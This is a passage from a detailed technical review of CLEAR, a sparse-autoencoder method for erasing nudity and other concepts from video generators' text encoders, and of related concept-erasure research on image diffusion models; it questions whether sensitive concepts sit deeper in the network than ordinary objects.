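For parachutes, Xie and colleagues trained with 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 prompt pairs. The generation rates were 8.2%, 15.0%, 16.8% and 10.2%, respectively, and overall consistency was 0.141, 0.121, 0.216 and 0.147. They recommend 2,000 pairs, which preserved the video best, and call the method reasonably robust to the amount of data.

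The figures follow no steady trend, though, and consistency varies by more than a third. Some of this variation may come from chance differences between training runs, including which block each run selected. The paper doesn't report the selected blocks for this test. Repeating the training several times with 2,000 pairs would show how much the results vary by chance.

### Other models and stated limits

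Because CLEAR edits the text encoder, it can also be used on image generators. On one of these, FLUX.1-dev, it lowered the nudity rate from 74.0% to 18.0%. It can evidently work with another type of encoder too. Xie and colleagues tested it on Text2Video-Zero, a video model that replaces T5 with the text encoder from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. The reported rate fell from 70.4% to 12.9%, but they don't name the target concept.

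These tests measure little of what the edit preserved. For FLUX.1-dev, the paper reports only the nudity rate. For Text2Video-Zero, it also reports imaging quality, which rose, and aesthetic quality, which fell from 0.549 to 0.512, but not similarity to the prompt. The paper also doesn't report which blocks CLEAR chose in either model, so readers can't tell from these tests whether the best depth for a concept is similar across encoders.

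Each concept needs its own training run, which is the limitation Xie and colleagues stress most. The autoencoders also take up storage. With 131,072 features and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the encoder and decoder matrices of one autoencoder hold about 1.07 billion weights, roughly a fifth as many as Wan2.2-5B. Xie and colleagues suggest sharing parameters or reusing feature dictionaries across concepts. The earlier image method in *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* deactivates features without retraining for each new concept, but according to Xie and colleagues, such methods fix the layer in advance or choose it by hand.

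CLEAR can erase a few concepts at once. Erasing parachutes and Van Gogh's style together reduced the share of frames with parachutes from 89.6% to 17.4%, about as much as erasing parachutes alone. Erasing Van Gogh's and Picasso's styles together lowered the similarity score for Rembrandt's style, which Xie and colleagues wanted to keep, from 0.157 to 0.132 with CLEAR and to 0.028 with T2VUnlearning.

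Suppression is weaker when prompts evoke nudity indirectly. Xie and colleagues also leave for future work concepts that are relations between things, and safety rules that depend on a provider's policy. Such rules would be hard to express in CLEAR's training data because the prompt pairs define the target only by whether nudity is present. A provider might allow nudity in a medical lesson but not in an advertisement.

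## Do sensitive concepts sit deeper than ordinary objects?

In Wan2.2-5B's text encoder, which has 24 blocks numbered from 0, CLEAR's search selected block 2 for English springers, block 6 for parachutes and block 18 for nudity. Xie and colleagues conclude that general objects sit in shallower layers, that "complex sensitive concepts" need deeper edits, and that semantic complexity determines the depth. But complexity is different from sensitivity, since a racial slur is a single word and a harmless chess position can be very complicated.

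### Ordinary objects at block 18

The paper contains two counterexamples. Xie and colleagues erased cassette players and chain saws together in one experiment, and the searches for both had ended at block 18, the same block as for nudity. So of the four objects for which they name a block, two lie early and two lie as deep as nudity. Block 18 would be an unsurprising result for nudity even if nothing set it apart from the objects.

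The late edits also worked well on these two objects. In the main results, CLEAR, presumably applied at block 18, eliminated cassette players and reduced chain saws to 12% of their original rate. It reduced English springers to 20% with edits at block 2 and parachutes to 21% with edits at block 6.

The manual search supports the claim only weakly. It selected block 8 for parachutes, 12 for English springers and 16 for nudity. Nudity still comes last, but the two objects have swapped places and the range has shrunk from 16 blocks to 8. With three concepts, nudity would come last a third of the time by chance.

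Block 16's margin over the next-best block was also small. The hand search tried only every fourth block, probably 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20. In a separate test of nudity at different depths, the generation rates at these blocks were 5.1%, 11.2%, 4.6%, 4.2% and 13.4%. A slightly different set of test videos could have made block 4 the best depth for nudity.

### Erasing nudity at every second block

The table gives the full results of that test on Wan2.2-5B. Consistency is the overall consistency score multiplied by 100.

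| Block | Nudity rate | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 67.3% | 23.12 |
| 2 | 6.2% | 8.12 |
| 4 | 5.1% | 7.12 |
| 6 | 1.9% | 10.22 |
| 8 | 11.2% | 9.61 |
| 10 | 2.6% | 4.97 |
| 12 | 4.6% | 10.97 |
| 14 | 1.5% | 7.38 |
| 16 | 4.2% | 9.96 |
| 18 | 32.9% | 19.31 |
| 20 | 13.4% | 16.45 |
| 22 | 28.0% | 18.48 |

In these figures, the generation rate stays between 1.5% and 11.2% up to block 16, then jumps. Block 18, which CLEAR uses, left more nudity than any other block tested. These results don't fit the "V-shaped" curves of generation rate against depth that Xie and colleagues describe, where the rate is lowest at the right block and rises on either side.

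Editing blocks 2 to 16 gave low nudity rates, but consistency fell by more than half at each of these blocks and by nearly four fifths at block 10. Much of the apparent success may come from losing the whole scene, since a clip without a person can't show nudity. After edits at blocks 18 to 22, the clips still resembled their prompts. On a charitable reading, a late edit is therefore the least destructive way to remove nudity, though an early edit suppresses it more.

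Consistency probably doesn't depend much on how separable nudity is at each block. Between blocks 2 and 16, the linear probes went from about 45 mistakes per 1,000 prompts to 6, while consistency rose only from 8.12 to 9.96. Between blocks 16 and 18, the probes barely improved, from 6 mistakes to 5, but consistency almost doubled. If separability determined how cleanly an edit works, consistency should have risen most around blocks 8 to 12, where the probes improved most.

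The autoencoder could account for the jump. Xie and colleagues don't say whether they trained a new one for each block in this test or reused the one specialised for block 18. A reused autoencoder would decompose the vectors at blocks 18 to 22 reasonably well but those at earlier blocks badly. Subtracting a multiple of badly chosen features would wreck almost any prompt.

### Depth or strength?

The edit's relative strength may also have unintentionally varied with depth. Because each block adds to the vector it receives, the vectors tend to grow. *Angular Steering* (2025) reports that their length increased exponentially with depth in every language model tested. An edit of fixed size is therefore smaller relative to a late vector than to an early one.

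Researchers who steer language models by adding vectors to their activations now often correct for this. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) sets the strength as a fraction of the length of each token's vector. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) gives the size of each edit relative to the typical activation at that layer, because raw coefficients aren't comparable between layers.

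The same edit settings can have very different effects at nearby layers. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) used a method in which edits get stronger as the activations grow. In one small language model, the same settings produced an edit about 2.5 times as strong at layer 24 as at layer 22, and the output became incoherent.

CLEAR's edit partly scales with the activation, because larger activations generally produce larger feature values. But the share of the activation that the mask assigns to the target still differs between blocks. The earlier parachute prompt had feature values (4, 2, 3) and a specificity mask of (0, 0.75, 1). If the three feature directions have length 1 and are at right angles, the activation has length 5.4, and at γ = 10 the edit has length 33.5, about six times as long. At a block where the parachute feature is only 0.5 and the other values are the same, the same γ gives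 an edit 3.5 times as long as the activation.

For nudity, changing the depth seems to have much the same effect as changing the strength. The next table pairs three blocks from the test above with three strengths that Xie and colleagues tried at block 18.

| Edit | Nudity rate | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Block 22 | 28.0% | 18.48 |
| Block 18, γ = 8 | 28.4% | 19.43 |
| Block 20 | 13.4% | 16.45 |
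| Block 18, γ = 10 | 11.1% | 17.54 |
| Block 6 | 1.9% | 10.22 |
| Block 18, γ = 12 | 3.2% | 9.33 |

The results within each pair are close, so moving the edit had about the same effect as making it stronger or weaker. Block 6, which CLEAR chose for parachutes, did slightly better on both measures than block 18 at γ = 12. Block 18 did slightly better than block 20.

The test by depth may have used a strength of γ = 8 or a little less, which could explain why block 18's nudity rate was 32.9% there and about 11% elsewhere. The block's consistency in that test was 19.31, almost the same as at γ = 8, where the nudity rate was 28.4%.

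A fairer experiment would adjust γ separately at each block until consistency reached the same value, say 17.5, and then compare how much nudity remained. If block 6 still left far more nudity than block 18, nudity would be harder to isolate early in the encoder. If the rates were similar, the choice of block would matter much less than the strength.

### Do early edits damage every prompt?

Erasing English springers at block 2 lowered consistency by 16%, while erasing nudity there lowered it by 65%. At block 6, erasing parachutes lowered it by 12% and erasing nudity by 56%. These differences count against a simple version of the idea that early edits are destructive whatever their target because all the later blocks build on the altered vectors.

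This is the best evidence in the paper that the two kinds of concept behave differently. The loss for objects is small, even though removing the main subject of a prompt should by itself reduce the score. The difference largely disappears at block 18, where consistency fell by 13% for chain saws, 32% for cassette players and, at γ = 10, 24% for nudity. Late edits therefore worked for both kinds of target, but early edits worked cleanly only for objects.

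However, the comparison isn't controlled. Each object had an autoencoder trained for its own block, but the nudity tests at blocks 2 and 6 may not have. The paper's list of settings doesn't include γ for objects, so the erasure strength may differ too. Erasing nudity at block 6 with an autoencoder trained there, and parachutes at block 18, would show whether the difference comes from the concept or the setup.

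### What the search rewards

The block CLEAR selects also depends on the two losses that guide its search. With the reconstruction loss alone, it selected similar blocks for English springers, parachutes and nudity, all from 13 to 15. Adding the contrastive loss moved the selection 13 blocks earlier for English springers and 7 blocks earlier for parachutes, but 4 blocks later for nudity. The gap between objects and nudity therefore comes from the contrastive loss.

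Wording could explain this effect. In an early block, the vector at "parachute" still largely reflects the word itself, so a few features might be enough to satisfy the loss. Nudity has no single usual name, and the features for "topless" and "wearing nothing" may not combine until later blocks. If so, a harmless concept with equally varied wording should also sit in later blocks.

Xie and colleagues attribute the choice of block 18 over a slightly later one to the reconstruction loss, so weighting the two losses differently might also lead to a different block for the same concept in the same encoder.

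### Familiarity and complexity

*Diffusion Lens* (Toker, Orgad and colleagues, 2024) shows more directly what a text encoder has computed at each depth. The method takes the vectors from an intermediate block, applies the encoder's final normalisation step, and gives them to an image generator in place of the encoder's final output. The resulting image shows what the generator can depict of the prompt from that block's vectors. The main experiments use DeepFloyd, an image generator whose 24-block T5 encoder is closely related to those in CogVideoX and Wan.

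People, and in some cases GPT-4V, judged the content of images generated from every fourth layer. Prompts for a single object, such as "a dog", began to give correct images between layers 4 and 16. Adding a colour, as in "a red dog", delayed this to layers 16 to 20, and two coloured objects took until layers 20 to 24. Objects often appeared well before the relationship between them did. For "a cake on a cloud", the image from layer 8 showed a cake decorated with a cloud, and only the image from the final layer showed the cake on top of the cloud.

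Familiarity also affected how early a concept appeared. Toker and colleagues compared common animals, such as the kangaroo, with rarer ones, such as the dik-dik, a small antelope. They classed animals as common or rare by visits to their Wikipedia pages, then checked this against how often the names occur in a large set of image captions. Common animals appeared as early as layer 8, while accurate images of rare ones came mainly from the top layers. Images generated from successive layers of the T5 encoder tended to show first some animal, then one of the right general type, and finally the right species.

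None of these concepts is sensitive, yet they cover almost the whole range of depths that Xie and colleagues report. Nudity in a prompt is often an attribute of a person, much as red is an attribute of the dog, and coloured objects appeared at layers 16 to 20, a range that includes block 18. A useful comparison would be to erase a harmless attribute of a person, such as a red coat or wet hair. If CLEAR also selected a late block for those, the depth of nudity would have an explanation unrelated to safety.

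Familiarity doesn't explain all of CLEAR's choices either. An English springer is a particular breed and presumably rarer in captions than a parachute, so *Diffusion Lens* would predict a later block for the dog. The search by hand gave block 12 for the dog and block 8 for the parachute, as predicted, but CLEAR's search gave block 2 for the dog and block 6 for the parachute. Xie and colleagues suggest that early texture information may be enough to suppress a breed. They didn't test this, and the edit at block 2 left some recognisable dogs that the edit at block 12 removed.

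Celebrities would be another good test. Toker and colleagues studied 30 well-known people and found that the encoder's earlier layers gave the generator enough information to draw a person, but recognisable faces emerged only in the final layers. If erasure works best at the same depth, CLEAR should choose very late blocks for celebrities.

*Diffusion Lens* measures when the generator can draw a concept, which may be later than when the encoder first represents it. The generator was trained to use only the encoder's final output, so it may fail to use information in an earlier form. The probes for nudity, for example, already worked well at block 0. Toker and colleagues also used mostly short prompts built from templates and did not test nudity.

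### Depth in language models

T5 is a language model, so research on where other language models form concepts is relevant. However, most of these models predict the next word and process each word using only the text before it, while T5's encoder also uses the text after it.

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), Palit, Draye and colleagues trained probes at each layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B for toxicity, film-review sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. The average probe score on positive examples rose most steeply at layer 22 for toxicity, 21 for sentiment, 15 for reasoning and 14 for truthfulness. Toxicity came last, but only one layer after sentiment. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, toxicity came before sentiment, at layer 14 compared with 15.

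Palit and colleagues could detect toxicity from the early layers of both models, before the steepest rise. Two features in Gemma's first layer, which respond to slurs and expletives, were important predictors of the toxicity probe's confidence. Toxicity is therefore shallow if depth is measured by where the concept is first detectable, but deep if it is measured by where the steepest rise occurs. Judging by the probes, nudity in Wan's encoder is similar.

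In studies of chat models, harmful requests are instead easiest to distinguish from harmless ones in the middle layers. *Selective Steering* (2026) projected the activations of Qwen2.5-7B onto a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts. The two groups overlapped in early layers, separated clearly in the middle and moved somewhat closer again in late layers. *Angular Steering* describes a similar peak in separation at an intermediate depth. These results may be weak evidence about nudity, because a request can be harmful without describing anything visual, but they do not support a rule that safety-related concepts are always deepest.

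A concept may not have a single depth. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, measured how far apart language models place texts with and without a concept, relative to the spread within each group. Across 35 models and seven concepts, including negation, sentiment and certainty, this separation often peaked in more than one region of layers. Each concept had an average of 2.2 such regions per model, so its depth depends on which region is used.

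The method of choosing the region changes the conclusions. Henry tested whether concepts come in the same order of depth in different models, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The median correlation was 0.05 using the region with the highest overall score, and 0.43 using the one with the tallest peak. The paper's first version reported 0.47 and treated the prediction as partly supported, but the second version withdraws that conclusion.

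Henry also cites a larger analysis of 17 concepts that gives Xie and colleagues some support. The concepts showed a moderate tendency towards a common order, from specificity, at an average of 21% of a model's depth, to exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of data, at 81%. Grammatical distinctions tended to come early and behaviour late. That could reflect complexity, as Xie and colleagues propose, or the kind of text used to express each concept. In a check on four models, replacing prompt pairs from one language model with pairs from many models changed a concept's peak depth by a median of 9.4 percentage points, which is more than two blocks in a 24-block encoder.

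*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched four language models for concepts without using labels, starting from the same set of tokens at every layer. It found many concepts near the input, fewest at 22% to 33% of the depth, and more again in later layers. The low point corresponds roughly to blocks 5 to 8 of a 24-block encoder, which include CLEAR's block for parachutes. This pattern didn't appear in a separate test for detecting about 175 preselected concepts, such as physics and country.

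Even a reliable measure of where a concept forms might not identify the best place to erase it. In experiments on older models such as GPT-2, removing a concept was about equally effective at any layer after it had formed, and removal in late layers did the least damage to other abilities. This contradicted Henry's prediction that removal would work best in the middle of the region where the concept forms. A late edit in a video model might similarly do less damage to the rest of the prompt, for reasons that have little to do with nudity.

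A single late layer may be enough to steer several concepts. Xenos and colleagues used one fixed layer per language model to steer emotions, personality traits, truthfulness and a range of topics, and still outperformed six other steering methods. But they compared ways of choosing a direction, so their results don't show how much a separate layer for each concept would have helped.

### One sensitive concept

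Nudity is the only sensitive concept for which Xie and colleagues report a block, although they also erase celebrities and artists' styles, which raise concerns about identity and copyright. Their claim that sensitive concepts and objects differ in depth is therefore based on comparing nudity with four objects, two of which share its block.

Nudity may not be typical of sensitive content either. *AEIOU* (2024) examined individual attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer, in the text encoder CLIP. In one head, prompts about violence and hate were separate from harmless prompts, but sexual prompts overlapped with the harmless ones. Other heads differed in what they could distinguish. If categories of unsafe content differ this much within a layer, they may well differ in depth too.

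Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, come closest to comparing two sensitive concepts. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the tenth of the 12 layers in Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder and used that layer to remove both nudity and violence. For nudity, the share of unsafe images on a public set of inappropriate prompts fell from 17.8% to 0.36%, and images for ordinary captions matched their text almost as well as before. This late layer evidently works for nudity, as block 18 does in Wan. But they chose it for both concepts together, so their results don't show whether the same depth works best for nudity and violence, or whether an ordinary object such as a parachute would have needed an earlier layer.

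## Does the image-making network also hold the two kinds of concept differently?

The denoiser has its own stack of blocks, so a concept could be easiest to remove at one depth in the encoder and at a quite different depth in the denoiser. Most of the evidence on this comes from image generators.

Some image generators are built much like the video models. PixArt-α, like Wan, encodes the prompt with a T5-type model and passes the encoding to the denoiser through cross-attention. FLUX, like CogVideoX, processes text and image in shared attention layers. But neither image generator has to keep a concept consistent from frame to frame, so their results are only a rough guide to video.

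### Finding the blocks that bring in a concept

Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, searched PixArt-α, FLUX and a third image generator, SANA, for the blocks through which a concept enters the picture. For each image patch i and text token j, they compute the token's attention contribution:

contᵢⱼ = ‖ Σₕ aᵢⱼʰ · vⱼʰ W_oʰ ‖

The sum runs over the attention heads h. In each head, a is the patch's attention weight on the token, v is the token's value vector, and W_o converts that vector into the form the block adds to the patch. The length of the summed vector measures how much the token changes the patch.

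Suppose there is one attention head, the patch's weight on "Batman" is 0.6, and the converted vector for "Batman" has length 5. "Batman" then contributes 0.6 × 5 = 3. A comma with a weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 0.1 contributes only 0.09, although it gets more attention.

Averaging over patches, prompts and random seeds gives every block a score for each concept. Zarei and colleagues then test whether the K highest-scoring blocks matter. The model generates an image from "the Batman walking through a desert", but those blocks receive "a character walking through a desert" instead. If Batman disappears, the model needed his name in those blocks to draw him. In PixArt-α, this only requires swapping the text input to cross-attention. FLUX updates its text vectors from block to block, so they run the model on both prompts and copy the neutral prompt's text vectors into the chosen blocks.

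The dataset covers 1,108 artists' styles, 50 safety-related concepts, 40 animals, 31 copyrighted characters, 30 celebrities and 20 landmarks. LLaVA, a vision-language model, checks whether the concept is still visible after the swap.

In FLUX, which has 57 blocks, the swap had a much larger effect on copyrighted characters, landmarks and celebrities than on animals. For characters, changing only two blocks noticeably reduced the image's similarity to the concept. Zarei and colleagues conclude that FLUX spreads its knowledge of animals over more blocks.

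FLUX may separate particular things from general kinds. Its division isn't between sensitive and ordinary concepts, because landmarks are harmless. Batman and the Eiffel Tower are each one specific thing with a fixed appearance, whereas panthers vary. Parachutes and English springers would then belong with the animals. Nudity is an attribute of a person, so it fits neither group well.

Zarei and colleagues also plot a curve for safety-related concepts, but they give no numbers for it and don't mention it when describing which categories are concentrated or spread out. Even precise numbers would reveal little about nudity alone, because the category also includes violence, such as "a dead body covered in blood". The neutral wording is also a problem, because replacing "a topless woman" with "a person" removes the woman as well as the nudity.

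How widely knowledge was spread across blocks depended heavily on the architecture. SANA concentrated most of it in a few of its 10 blocks, while PixArt-α distributed it more widely over its 28. The spread also varied between concepts in the same category. In PixArt-α, swapping four blocks was enough to remove about 80% of the artists' styles, but Picasso typically needed six to eight and Van Gogh about twelve. A study that used Van Gogh to represent all styles would therefore overestimate how widely the model spreads them.

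The attention contribution is a useful but imperfect guide to the important blocks. As a check, Zarei and colleagues also tried every run of six neighbouring blocks in PixArt-α. The best run lowered the style score by 0.081, compared with 0.070 for the six blocks their method selected. Their method could have chosen that run, so its ranking must have missed a better set.

Knowing which blocks hold a concept helped with erasing it. Retraining only five of PixArt-α's 28 blocks removed artists' styles about as well as retraining all of them, used roughly 30% less memory and did less damage to related concepts. The paper describes this test for styles and copyrighted characters, so the result doesn't show whether retraining so few blocks could remove nudity.

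### Nudity and parachutes in the same block

*Concept Acupuncturist* directly compares nudity with ordinary objects. Its main model is SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) that makes an image in one to four steps. The model's denoiser is a U-Net, an older design that shrinks the image's representation in stages and then enlarges it.

The search covers four cross-attention blocks for which researchers had already published sparse autoencoders. Earlier work had linked one of these blocks to the overall composition, one to low-level content, one to added detail, and one to colour and style. *Concept Acupuncturist* gives each feature in each block a score:

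score = μ_c / Σμ_c − μ_other / Σμ_other

Here μ_c is the feature's average activation on prompts with the concept, μ_other is its average on prompts without it, and each sum runs over all features in the block. A feature that accounts for 5% of the activity on nudity prompts and 1% on the others scores 0.04. The method edits the block that contains the highest-scoring feature. The table lists that block and how many of its features passed the cutoff.

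| Concept | Chosen block | Features in SDXL-Turbo | Features in SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | Composition | 2 | 2 |
| Church | Composition | 8 | 7 |
| Parachute | Composition | 9 | 9 |
| Van Gogh's style | Colour and style | 2 | 5 |

Nudity and parachutes are in the same block in both models. This doesn't contradict the text-encoder results of Xie and colleagues, which concern a different network, but it doesn't support a general rule that the two concepts need edits at different depths. The search had only four candidate blocks, so it could have missed a smaller difference.

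A painter's style is the only concept in a different block. *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) found a similar division in Stable Diffusion 1.5 by disabling one cross-attention block at a time. Disabling one block almost removed the style, while disabling the block before it did the most damage to objects, although they remained visible. ESD and *CleanVideo* also either treated styles as the exception or found that they were. The evidence that denoisers separate styles from visible things is therefore better than the evidence that they separate nudity from objects.

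Nudity and objects do differ in how many features must be suppressed to remove them. Suppressing a single feature removed nudity, but suppressing each of the five most active church features on its own did not remove churches. *Concept Acupuncturist* suggests that a church has several distinct parts, such as spires and walls, each with its own features.

But the way the method compares prompts may exaggerate this difference. The prompts with and without the concept form matched pairs for nudity and Van Gogh, but not for objects, where the prompts without the target may show other objects in other settings. Parachute prompts probably mention the sky more often than the comparison prompts, so the method could count a sky feature as a parachute feature.

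The cutoff also affects how many features are listed for a concept, because it is a fifth of the highest score in the block. If nudity's top feature scores 0.10, its other features need at least 0.02 to count, whereas if parachute's top feature scores 0.03, the others need only 0.006. A concept with one dominant feature therefore gets a short list even if many other features respond to it weakly.

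### How completely the concepts disappeared

*Concept Acupuncturist* measures forgetting success, the percentage of images in which a classifier no longer finds the target concept. In one set of single-concept runs on SDXL-Turbo, success was 98% for nudity, 92.4% for Van Gogh, 80% for churches and 40% for parachutes. The next table lists these figures with results from the paper's other tests.

| Test | Nudity | Van Gogh | Church | Parachute |
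|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo, single-concept runs | 98.0% | 92.4% | 80.0% | 40.0% |
| SDXL-Turbo, one step | 94.2% | 95.9% | 84.4% | 45.6% |
| SDXL-Turbo, four steps | 97.6% | 62.5% | 70.4% | 46.0% |
| SDXL, 30 steps | 99.2% | 93.6% | 64.0% | 100.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, 50 steps | 96.0% | 91.6% | 96.0% | 98.0% |

Nudity was easy to remove in every test, and parachutes were hard to remove only in SDXL-Turbo. The paper attributes this difficulty to parachute features being less cleanly separated, but the cause must lie at least partly in SDXL-Turbo itself or in how it generates images. Parachute removal had a 100% success rate in SDXL, even though it uses the same autoencoders and eight of the nine selected parachute features are the same.

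The settings also differed between concepts, which could affect comparisons. The method multiplies the most relevant feature by a negative number, then retrains the block to reproduce the result. On SDXL-Turbo, this multiplier was −8 for nudity and −5 for parachutes, so the parachute edit was weaker. A second setting, which controls how strongly training protects other content, was ten times as high for parachutes. These choices would make parachutes harder to remove, though SDXL reached 100% with the same parachute settings. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, where parachute removal had high success, the multiplier was −120 for parachutes and −17.5 for nudity.

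Sharing a block may make it harder to erase two concepts together. When *Concept Acupuncturist* removed nudity and Van Gogh's style, which are in different blocks, the success rate for each stayed within half a percentage point of its single-concept result. When it removed churches and parachutes, which share a block, one after the other, the success rate for churches dropped from 80% to 64%. Nudity and parachutes also share a block, but the paper doesn't report testing them together.

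### How many features does nudity need?

Other sparse autoencoders reverse this order, using more features for nudity than for objects. *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja) used an average of 1.9 features to remove an object and one to remove a style. *SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026), which compared its own method with SAeUron, reports that SAeUron needed 205 features to remove nudity.

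The training data could explain much of this gap. Cywiński and Deja trained their object autoencoder on prompts that repeatedly named the same 20 objects, such as bears and sandwiches. For the nudity test, Cassano and colleagues describe training on 30,000 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. A sparse autoencoder is unlikely to learn a separate feature for something that rarely appears in its training data, so nudity may have ended up spread across many features that mainly represent other things.

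Cassano and colleagues show that training can change how concentrated a concept is. They begin with an ordinary sparse autoencoder and assign each concept to its highest-scoring feature. Further training then adds a penalty for every example that contains the concept:

−log(1 / (1 + exp(−v)))

where v is the assigned feature's value before the autoencoder discards weak activations. At v = 0 the penalty is 0.69, and at v = 3 it is 0.05, so training pushes the feature to respond strongly whenever the concept is present. For flowers, the highest feature score rose from 0.0166 to 0.0404. The image generator itself didn't change, only the dictionary used to describe it.

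SAEmnesia edits one feature per concept for objects and styles, but this worked less well for nudity. On a public set of inappropriate prompts, the NudeNet detector found 743 exposed body parts in images from the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4, 47 after one feature was edited, and 9 after two were. SAeUron, which uses 205 features, left 18. Cassano and colleagues suggest that nudity was too unevenly represented in the training data for one feature to capture it fully.

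The difference between SAeUron's 18 detections and SAEmnesia's 9 is smaller than it looks, because 10 of SAeUron's and 4 of SAEmnesia's were armpits, bellies or feet. Excluding those leaves 8 detections for SAeUron and 5 for SAEmnesia.

SAEmnesia also needed a multiplier of −600 for the two nudity features, compared with an average of −6.6 for objects. The method multiplies this number by the feature's average activation, which can differ widely between dictionaries, so the nudity edit may not have been 90 times as strong. But the edit wasn't necessarily small just because it changed only two features.

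The next table compares the counts.

| Method | Nudity | Objects | Styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Acupuncturist, SDXL-Turbo | 2 | 8 and 9 | 2 |
| SAeUron, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 | 205 | 1.9 on average | 1 |
| SAEmnesia, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The counts come from different models, blocks and dictionaries, so they can't establish whether nudity is inherently more spread out than an object. At most, SAeUron's and SAEmnesia's figures for nudity in the same model show how much a count depends on the autoencoder.

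### Editing the first block to change the last

Unlike CLEAR, which edits the same block where the concept should disappear, Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026) edit one block to change the output of another. In *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, they retrain only the first block of the CLIP text encoder. The retraining is meant to make prompts for the target concept produce different vectors at the last block. One version aims for random vectors, and the other for the vectors of a substitute or of a prompt with the nudity direction subtracted.

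Lee and colleagues illustrate the effect with t-SNE plots of the first and last blocks before and after erasure. The targets include two styles (Fauvism and Van Gogh's) and two objects (dogs and towers). In the last block, the target's points move away while the others stay roughly in place. In the first block, most points hardly move except near the target. Lee and colleagues describe the same pattern for styles and objects, but they describe no such plot for nudity. The plots also show only the effect of an edit, so they don't establish the depth at which the unmodified encoder separates a concept from the rest of a prompt.

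Their other tests do include nudity, which Lee and colleagues consider more abstract than styles or objects because it depends on a combination of cues such as posture and exposed skin. They first tried an existing method, Diff-QuickFix, which edits only the first block without using the last. It worked well for objects. The target was unrecognisable in 94% of images, and a classifier still recognised other objects 98% of the time. For nudity, it reduced the share of unsafe images from 17.8% to 2.0%, but similarity between ordinary captions and their images fell from 0.315 to 0.289. In another test, pushing the first block's output in random directions removed nearly all nudity but cut similarity from 0.310 to 0.187.

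This resembles Xie and colleagues' finding that early edits remove objects cleanly but damage the scene when the target is nudity. The resemblance is loose because the object and nudity tests measure the preserved content differently.

Yet the new method removed nudity by changing the same early block. Its second version cut the share of unsafe outputs to 0.7% and kept similarity to ordinary captions at 0.306, close to the original 0.315. An early edit therefore doesn't have to do much damage if training takes its later effects into account, which CLEAR's training does not do.

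Lee and colleagues also combined their edited text encoder with methods that retrain the denoiser. On FLUX, a denoiser method called EraseAnything lowered the share of unsafe outputs from 4.5% to 2.6%, and adding the edited text encoder lowered it to 1.6%. Similarity to ordinary captions stayed at 0.305. The two edits evidently work on partly different cases, so even if nudity is located in one network, editing the other can still help.

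### Which concept is harder to remove from a denoiser?

If sensitive concepts were always harder to isolate, nudity should be harder to remove than objects with every method. *Concept Acupuncturist* tested several methods on the same model, including ConceptPrune, which switches off neurons linked to the target. The table shows residual shares calculated from the paper's results for SDXL-Turbo with four steps.

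| Method | Nudity | Church | Parachute | Van Gogh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 85% | 97% | 18% | 107% |
| UCE | 79% | 94% | 65% | 51% |
| ConceptPrune | 33% | 79% | 80% | 37% |
| SAeUron | 85% | 81% | 84% | 77% |
| Concept Acupuncturist | 3% | 30% | 55% | 41% |

Nudity was the easiest concept to erase for ConceptPrune and Concept Acupuncturist, but the hardest by a small margin for SAeUron. For ESD and UCE, it fell between the two objects. ESD's low figure for parachutes probably overstates its success, because its images became abstract and cartoonish, which could also stop a classifier from recognising what they show. Even without that figure, no order of difficulty fits all five methods.

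These percentages also depend on the detectors, since *Concept Acupuncturist* uses one classifier for nudity and style and another for objects. But it uses the same classifiers for every method, so the change in the methods' order must come from the methods or how they interact with the model.

The evidence from image generators therefore gives little reason to expect nudity to be harder to isolate than a parachute in a video denoiser. The part of the network where a concept is easiest to remove depends on the concept and the architecture, but does not differ consistently between sensitive concepts and ordinary objects.

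The prompt swap that Zarei and colleagues used would be a practical way to test Wan, which also uses cross-attention. Researchers could take the concept-free prompt from each of CLEAR's pairs, give it only to selected blocks, and record which blocks' swaps remove the concept from the clip. This would require generating many clips but no training, and the same procedure would apply to both concepts.

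## What else is lost when nudity is removed, compared with an object?

A method that removes nudity and parachutes equally well may still damage different things in each case. Nudity shares features with skin, posture and clothed bodies, so too strong an edit can also remove the person. A parachute shares features with the sky, its usual setting, and with similar objects such as kites.

Removing nudity also usually means adding clothes that the prompt never mentioned, because a person who stays in the video has to be wearing something. If the parachute is removed from a desert scene, by contrast, sky can fill the space and the video still makes sense.

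### Concepts that appear together

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, studied what else image generators lose when a target concept is erased. They divide the concepts that tend to appear with the target into harmful ones, which should also be erased, and benign ones, which should stay and which they call CARE, an abbreviation drawn from the title. When nudity is the target, "naked" should be erased and "person" should stay. Stars should stay when Van Gogh's style is erased, and fresh water should stay when the tench, a fish, is erased.

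To measure the loss, they give the edited model prompts that contain the benign concept w*, such as "person". CLIP then compares each image with that word and with 80 unrelated object names. The CARE score is the share of images that match w* best:

score = (1/S) Σ 1[CLIP(xₛ, w*) ≥ CLIP(xₛ, w) for every other word w]

where S is the number of images and the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Human judges also counted the images that showed people, stars or fresh water, and their counts correlated strongly with the score (r = 0.905).

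The table gives the scores for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and four erasure methods. STEREO searches for text vectors that bring the concept back and trains the model against them. Kim, Lee and colleagues propose ReCARE.

| Method | Person, after erasing nudity | Stars, after erasing Van Gogh | Fresh water, after erasing tench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| ESD | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
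| AdvUnlearn | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
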